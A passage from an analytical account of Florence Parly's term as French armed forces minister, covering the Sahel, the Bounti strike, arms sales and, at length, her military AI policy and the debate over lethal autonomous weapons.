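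Her plan for military families, announced in October 2017, cost about 300 million euros over five years. Soldiers move often and at short notice, which disrupts their partners' jobs and their children's schooling. The plan gave them earlier notice of transfers, more nursery places, better housing and free internet access in barracks. The 2021 budget added 237 million euros for soldiers' accommodation and more compensation for moving, according to Theatrum Belli's *Audition de la Ministre des Armées Florence PARLY* (2020). Gassilloud and colleagues judged that the ministry had carried out the plan satisfactorily. But the ministry still struggled to keep people, and many buildings remained in poor repair after decades of neglect.

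### The Sahel

When Parly took office, more than 4,000 French soldiers in Operation Barkhane were fighting jihadist groups across five countries, from Mauritania to Chad. She told deputies in July 2017 that France had contained the threat but not eradicated it, and that a military solution would not be enough. Four years later, France had about 5,100 soldiers in the region. The violence had spread through central Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, and Malian officers had overthrown their government twice in nine months.

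In June 2021 Macron announced the end of Barkhane in its existing form. A smaller French presence would work with Takuba, a task force of European special forces for which Parly had spent two years seeking contributions. That September the Malian prime minister, Choguel Maïga, told the United Nations that France was abandoning his country "in mid-flight". Parly called the accusation indecent, given how many French soldiers had died there, and denied that France was leaving. But Mali's military rulers brought in Russian mercenaries, relations collapsed, and in February 2022 Macron ordered a full withdrawal from Mali, which the army completed three months after Parly left office. Takuba ended in June 2022.

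Macron made the main decisions, the chief of the defence staff ran the campaign, and the 2015 peace agreement depended on Malian politicians. Parly is more responsible for Takuba. She persuaded other European countries to send soldiers, but the force was small and came late.

### The strike at Bounti

On 3 January 2021, two French Mirage 2000D jets bombed a gathering near the village of Bounti in central Mali. Local people said the jets had hit a wedding. The French army said it had watched the group, some forty adult men, by drone for more than an hour and had identified them as jihadists. Human Rights Watch (2021) asked France and Mali to investigate impartially and to compensate victims if the strike proved unlawful.

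MINUSMA, the UN peacekeeping mission in Mali, published its inquiry on 30 March. Its investigators had met at least 200 people in groups, interviewed more than a hundred by telephone and visited the site on 25 January. MINUSMA confirmed that about a hundred civilians had gathered for a wedding celebration, among them five armed men presumed to belong to the jihadist group Katiba Serma. The strike killed at least 22 people, 19 of them civilians and three of them suspected fighters, according to UN News (2021).

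Parly's ministry replied the same day. Its *Réaction au rapport de la Minusma sur les frappes de janvier* (Ministère des Armées, 2021) welcomed the UN's ability to investigate independently but rejected the findings. The ministry maintained that the strike had targeted an identified terrorist group. It argued that the UN had set unverifiable local testimony and unsupported hypotheses against "robust" French intelligence. Two days after the UN report came out, Parly called for unity among the forces fighting in the Sahel during a visit to Bamako, the Malian capital (Financial Afrik, 2021).

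The objection to the UN investigators' method has some force. Witnesses in an area where jihadists operate may fear them or sympathise with them, and the investigators arrived three weeks after the strike. But the investigators had many witnesses, and they acknowledged the presence of armed men, which a one-sided account would have left out. Bellingcat's *France Targeted ‘Terrorists’ with a US-Made Bomb in Mali* (2022) noted that they found no physical trace of weapons at the site and that most of the dead were men over 40. France never published the drone footage or the intelligence that it said settled the matter. The public evidence better supports the UN account. The military command was responsible for choosing the target, and Parly was responsible for France's reply, in which she asked the public to trust unpublished evidence.

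### Arms sales: Yemen, Australia and Indonesia

France had sold weapons to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had been fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen since 2015. In January 2019 Parly said on the radio that she knew of no French weapons being used directly in the war. That April the investigative outlet Disclose published a classified French military intelligence note from September 2018. According to the note, 48 French-made Caesar howitzers were on the Saudi side of the border, an estimated 436,000 people lived within their range, and Emirati Leclerc tanks were inside Yemen.

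Parly answered that she had no proof that French arms had killed civilians there. The government added that most of these weapons were in defensive positions, away from the front line. The note does not contradict her on civilian deaths, because its estimate of who lived within range does not show who was hit. But it does contradict her January statement, because it described the howitzers as supporting the coalition's advance, and guns on Saudi soil can fire into Yemen. Military intelligence reports to the defence minister, so either she had not taken in her own service's findings or she was choosing her words very narrowly. Although the prime minister's office authorised the exports, Parly made the public statement herself.

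Australia had ordered twelve submarines from France before Parly became minister. In 2017 she listed the contract among France's export successes and credited her predecessor Jean-Yves Le Drian with an active sales policy. On 15 September 2021 Australia dropped the programme, by then worth about 90 billion Australian dollars, after giving the French government only hours' notice. It also announced AUKUS, a pact with the United States and Britain that would give it nuclear-powered submarines.

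Critics in France asked how ministers had missed the signs. Australian officials had complained for years about costs and delays, and in June 2021 the head of the country's defence department had said he was considering alternatives. Parly and Le Drian, by then foreign minister, issued a joint statement condemning the decision as a breach of the spirit of cooperation between the two countries. They had reason to feel misled, because two weeks earlier, after talks with both of them, the Australian ministers had signed a statement stressing the programme's importance. Parly's ministry also said that Australia had written on the day of the announcement to say it was satisfied with the submarine's expected performance. More attention to the complaints might have given France some warning, but Parly had little to offer that could compete with the American nuclear technology and closer alliance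 with Washington that Australia wanted.

Parly was more directly involved in the sale to Indonesia. In February 2022, after talks she led with the Indonesian defence minister, Prabowo Subianto, Indonesia agreed to buy 42 Rafale fighters for 8.1 billion dollars. The order took effect in three stages, the last in January 2024. Some earlier Rafale exports had reduced France's own fleet. To win those customers, France had sold them used aircraft from its air force, and the Cour des comptes pointed out that the programming law had set aside no money to replace those aircraft.

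### The generals' letter

On 21 April 2021, sixty years to the day after the attempted coup by French generals in Algiers, the magazine *Valeurs actuelles* published an open letter from about twenty retired generals. They accused the government of weakness towards Islamism and warned of a civil war in which serving soldiers would have to intervene. More than a thousand other people signed, most of them former soldiers. Chemins de mémoire explains that French soldiers may hold any opinion but may express it only off duty and with restraint, and that breaking this rule can lead to penalties as severe as dismissal. Parly called the letter irresponsible, said that its authors spoke only for themselves, and asked Lecointre to punish any serving soldiers who had signed, of whom he identified eighteen.

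## What did she decide about AI and autonomous weapons?

Parly made AI a priority for the French armed forces, and in April 2019 she promised that France would never deploy fully autonomous lethal weapons. She defined those weapons so narrowly that the promise covered nothing France owned or planned to buy. Campaigners objected that France would support only a political declaration against such weapons, not a binding treaty.

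### The Saclay speech

Parly presented her policy in *Intelligence artificielle et défense* to researchers at Saclay, a science district south of Paris, on 5 April 2019. Macron had already made defence one of four priority sectors in the 2018 national AI strategy. Parly argued that the armies of the main powers were "already sharpening their algorithms" and that France could not risk falling behind. She mentioned Gene Lee, a former American fighter pilot and instructor who lost a simulated air battle in 2016 to a program that could react 250 times faster than a person.

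She chose six fields for investment.

| Priority field | What she expected AI to do |
|---|---|
| Decisions and planning | Give commanders better options when they have little time |
| Intelligence | Search large volumes of data for useful connections |
| Collaborative combat | Let aircraft, tanks, ships and drones communicate and act together |
| Robotics | Clear sea mines with swarms of underwater robots, carry loads, evacuate the wounded |
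| Cyberspace | Counter attacks that come too fast for people alone |
| Logistics and maintenance | Predict faults in frigate engines, Rafale fighters and C-130J transport aircraft |

Maintenance was perhaps the most useful of these to Parly, because so many of the forces' aircraft could not fly. The US Air Force had announced that AI had raised the availability of its aircraft by 25 per cent, a figure Parly said "makes us dream".

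She confirmed that the ministry would spend 100 million euros a year on AI from 2019 to 2025, as she had announced in 2018. That was about 0.3 per cent of the 2019 defence budget. At Saclay she said the money was for the "core" of AI and that the real total was much higher, because AI would go into every weapons programme. Within a week the deputy Loïc Kervran asked her about funding in *Intelligence artificielle dans les armées*, and she told him that the 100 million would cover all technologies linked to AI. The two descriptions don't match, which makes the target harder to check.

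Parly also announced that the ministry would have 200 AI specialists by 2023, up from the 50 she had announced a year earlier. About half would work at a technical centre of the defence procurement agency in Bruz, Brittany. A team of about ten experts in the Defence Innovation Agency would coordinate the work. She did not want a separate "army of AI", and she expected specialists to work on everything from combat to the ministry's accounts.

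She acknowledged that some AI methods were too immature for critical uses, and that a mistake in detecting a mine matters more than a mistake in recommending a film. An enemy could tamper with the data used to train a system or hack it remotely. People could pass on biases to it, and a piece of sticky tape could confuse it. She had asked the procurement agency to write a guide to developing such systems safely. Soldiers would still learn to operate their equipment when the automatic functions failed.

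### What the promise covered

Parly set three principles for military AI: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of command. People would define and approve the rules under which a weapon operated and opened fire, however automated it was. She also strengthened the legal review that new weapons must pass. But she did not say how much control was "sufficient", which is most of the practical difficulty.

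Parly said France refused to leave life-or-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. France would not deploy fully autonomous lethal weapons, which she described as systems able to act without any human supervision and to change the limits of their mission or even give themselves new missions. "Terminator will not march on 14 July," she said, referring to the annual military parade in Paris. She also said that no such weapons existed in any theatre of operations, and that they had no military value for a state whose armies respected international law.

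A weapon can be highly automated without meeting that description. SENIT, for example, is a family of combat systems that French warships have carried since the 1960s. De Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020), in *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, explain that the crew can switch its missile defence to automatic mode. It then reacts in a fraction of a second, reassigns weapons and targets as the threat changes, and constantly recalculates the order in which it fires. Nobody approves each shot, but the system is still permitted under Parly's definition because the crew chose the mode and the system cannot take on any task other than defending the ship by itself.

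The same two deputies, who led a National Assembly inquiry into these weapons, also used a six-level scale of autonomy. At the fifth level, a weapon selects its own target and decides to fire, but a supervisor can switch it off. They counted a weapon as fully autonomous only at the sixth level, where nobody can stop it without destroying it.

### The dispute over a treaty

France had raised the issue of autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. By late 2018, 26 states wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. France and Germany instead proposed a legally non-binding political declaration.

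Campaigners called this inadequate. The fullest statement of their case in France is *Pourquoi la France doit s’opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018), by the Campagne contre les robots tueurs. The campaign, known in English as Stop Killer Robots, was then a coalition of 85 organisations in 48 countries. It wanted France to start negotiating a binding treaty at once. It used "killer robot" for any system that, once activated, could choose and attack a target without human control, whether or not it could rewrite its mission.

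The campaign argued that leaving the choice to kill to a machine was immoral in itself. The laws of war require soldiers to tell fighters from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military gain, which the campaign said takes an understanding of people and situations that no machine has or will have in the foreseeable future. If a machine killed unlawfully, a court might be unable to hold anyone fully responsible, since neither the programmer nor the commander could have foreseen everything it did. Governments might also go to war more easily if they could fight without risking their own soldiers.

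In December 2018 the centrist deputy Erwan Balanant asked Parly, in *Position de la France sur les armes létales autonomes*, whether France supported a total ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Her ministry answered on 19 March 2019, seventeen days before the Saclay speech, that opening treaty negotiations immediately "would not be the right response". It said that states had not agreed on a definition and that current technology gave no prospect of such weapons soon. It also argued that the main powers able to build them would probably not ratify a ban, so it would bind only the states least likely to be concerned. The ministry preferred to keep every major power in the talks and agree on shared principles first.

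The campaign had already replied to these points. States settle definitions during treaty negotiations, and a political declaration would need a definition too. States can also ban a weapon before it exists, as they did with blinding lasers under the same convention that France wanted to use. On the absence of some powers, the campaign credited the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines with drastically reducing the number of victims. France had once argued that cluster munitions were indispensable and that existing law was enough, but it later signed the treaty banning them and destroyed its stocks.

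The ministry's argument about definitions is its weakest, since Parly offered a usable definition at Saclay less than three weeks later. Its argument about ratification is much stronger. The United States, Russia, India and Pakistan have all stayed outside the mine treaty, and a country facing an enemy with autonomous weapons would gain little from a ban that the enemy had not signed. This is a reason to doubt that a treaty would be enough, but it does not show that asking for one would do harm. France had already given up these weapons and said they were useless to it.

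The inquiry by de Ganay and Gouttefarde explains why the government was still reluctant. The deputies warned that a broad reading of "lethal" and "autonomous" could lead to a ban on existing systems that France relied on for part of its defence. France would have given up nothing under a treaty that used Parly's definition, but one that used the campaign's might have restricted weapons like the ship defences described above.

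### What the inquiry found

The two deputies published their findings in July 2020, after about thirty hearings. They concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not exist but could appear in the medium term, and that no army wanted them, because a commander must be able to take back control and change orders. The deputies also concluded that partially autonomous weapons were certain to spread. They backed the government's position that the talks should continue under the existing convention, and feared that a preventive ban would hold back French research on military AI while less scrupulous countries carried on.

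They regarded the eleven guiding principles that the convention's member states had adopted by consensus in 2019 as a French diplomatic success. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies to all weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. When the Communist deputy André Chassaigne asked whether anyone could enforce them, Gouttefarde acknowledged that they were political and not legally binding. He hoped they would lead to a treaty one day (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2020), so his disagreement with the campaigners was partly about timing.

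The inquiry was less fair to the campaigners on definitions. De Ganay and Gouttefarde wrote that most campaign groups counted even remotely piloted drones as autonomous weapons, but the campaign's 2018 report distinguishes drone strikes, in which a person still decides to fire, from killer robots. The deputies' working definition, a weapon that chooses and engages a target alone in a changing environment, is closer to the campaign's than to Parly's.

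At the same session another deputy, Jacques Marilossian, raised a problem for the claim that full autonomy has no military value. France, Germany and Spain were planning a fighter aircraft that would fly with escort drones. An enemy could jam or hack the link to those drones, and one solution would be a drone that needed no link. Such weapons become more tempting, even to a law-abiding army, the more a future war depends on fragile communications.

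### The strategy and the Defence Ethics Committee

The ministry turned the speech into a full strategy in September 2019. The Ministère des Armées' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019) kept her six fields and added a seventh, administration and support. The task force was cautious about existing AI, which coped badly with unfamiliar surroundings and sometimes made crude errors that were hard to explain. Civilian companies could supply the ministry's office software, but they did not build systems for radar, sonar or infrared data, so the ministry would have to invest in those itself. The task force also expected AI to help soldiers distinguish fighters from civilians. This is plausible if the systems work well, but the weaknesses the report describes give some reason for doubt.

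At Saclay Parly had also promised a permanent ethics committee, and said France would be the first major military power to have one. On 10 January 2020 she installed its 18 members, who included soldiers, scientists, doctors and philosophers. Bernard Pêcheur was chair and General Henri Bentégeat vice-chair. The members could choose their own subjects and question anyone they wished, and she asked them to speak freely. Her first two questions to them were about "augmented" soldiers, whose abilities technology or drugs might improve, and about autonomous weapons.

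The committee was also meant to help the ministry argue its case. In *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense* (2020), Parly told the members that their work would allow a considered answer to "attacks" on military AI, which she said were already happening in Europe and beyond. She had chosen all the members herself, and she restated France's refusal of fully autonomous weapons before asking for their view of it, so they were unlikely to contradict her on that point.

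They did not, but they did make the policy more precise. The Comité d’éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie dans les systèmes d’armes létaux* (2021), dated 29 April, separates two categories:

- Fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA) can change their own operating rules, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond the limits first set for them. They can then calculate a decision to act without a commander assessing the situation.
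- Partially autonomous lethal weapons (SALIA) can also make some decisions, including in identifying, intercepting and engaging targets. But a commander must first assess the situation and assign them the task, within limits of time and place, and they must have safeguards that stop them from going beyond it.

The committee opposed making, exporting or using weapons in the first category because they would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitution and military ethics, and could not be guaranteed to comply with humanitarian law. But it wanted research to continue so that France could defend itself if an enemy used them.

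It accepted the second category under strict conditions. Commanders would set an objective, limits and rules of engagement for every mission, and only they could change the objective. One weapon could not give another a task beyond the original limits. Designers would include an emergency shutdown "if appropriate", which is a weak condition for a weapon that may engage targets by itself.

The committee went further than the parliamentary inquiry by allowing commanders to delegate engagement itself, as long as they had set the limits. In the inquiry, de Ganay and Gouttefarde had said that a commander could never hand the decision to fire to an autonomous system. The committee also admitted that a weapon exceeding its limits might, in exceptional cases, bring a military advantage, and that a commander might then find this acceptable. It therefore wanted the boundary between the two categories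 to rest on technical and organisational safeguards, not only on the good conduct of users.

The ministry said it would study the opinion and that it condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons, according to the trade site ActuIA. This commitment was broader than Parly's promise at Saclay, which was only not to deploy them, but it still applied only to weapons that met the narrow definition.

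### Results by 2021 and after

Parly reported on her progress in a speech at the Creil air base, north of Paris, on 10 May 2021. The text, published by the Ministère des Armées, gives figures for two of her targets.

| Target | Position in May 2021 |
|---|---|
| 100 million euros a year | 102 million in 2020, over 110 million planned for 2021 |
| 200 specialists by 2023 | 73 recruited since 2019 |

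Spending was on course, but recruitment was slower. To reach 200 even by the end of 2023, the ministry would have had to hire noticeably faster than in the first two years. Parly blamed the slow hiring on competition from the big technology companies. She also said that the programming law devoted "more than half a billion" euros to AI up to 2025, though seven years at 100 million a year would total 700 million.

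The ministry had also partnered with four public research bodies and revised its guide to safe development. It was preparing to move Artemis, its own platform for processing very large amounts of data, from trials to industrial production. Small companies and laboratories had received nearly 35 per cent of its AI investment in 2019 and 2020.

At Creil she repeated that France would "always say no to killer robots", and said the committee's opinion supported this. Her main example was hypersonic missiles, which she said could fly from Dunkirk to Nice in twelve minutes. Leaders with so little time, she said, would need AI to examine every possible response and act at the right pace. Working at that speed leaves people less chance to question the AI's proposals. Her principle of sufficient human control applies to such cases, but she did not explain in either speech how a commander would exercise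 it in a few minutes.

Her successors have built on this policy. On 1 May 2024, when Sébastien Lecornu was minister, the ministry gained a dedicated AI agency, AMIAD. The Comité d’éthique de la défense later issued a broader opinion on the military use of AI, with nine principles and twelve recommendations. At the United Nations, the definition of autonomous weapons was still unsettled after Parly left office. *Systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General, lists governments' differing definitions eleven years after France raised the subject.
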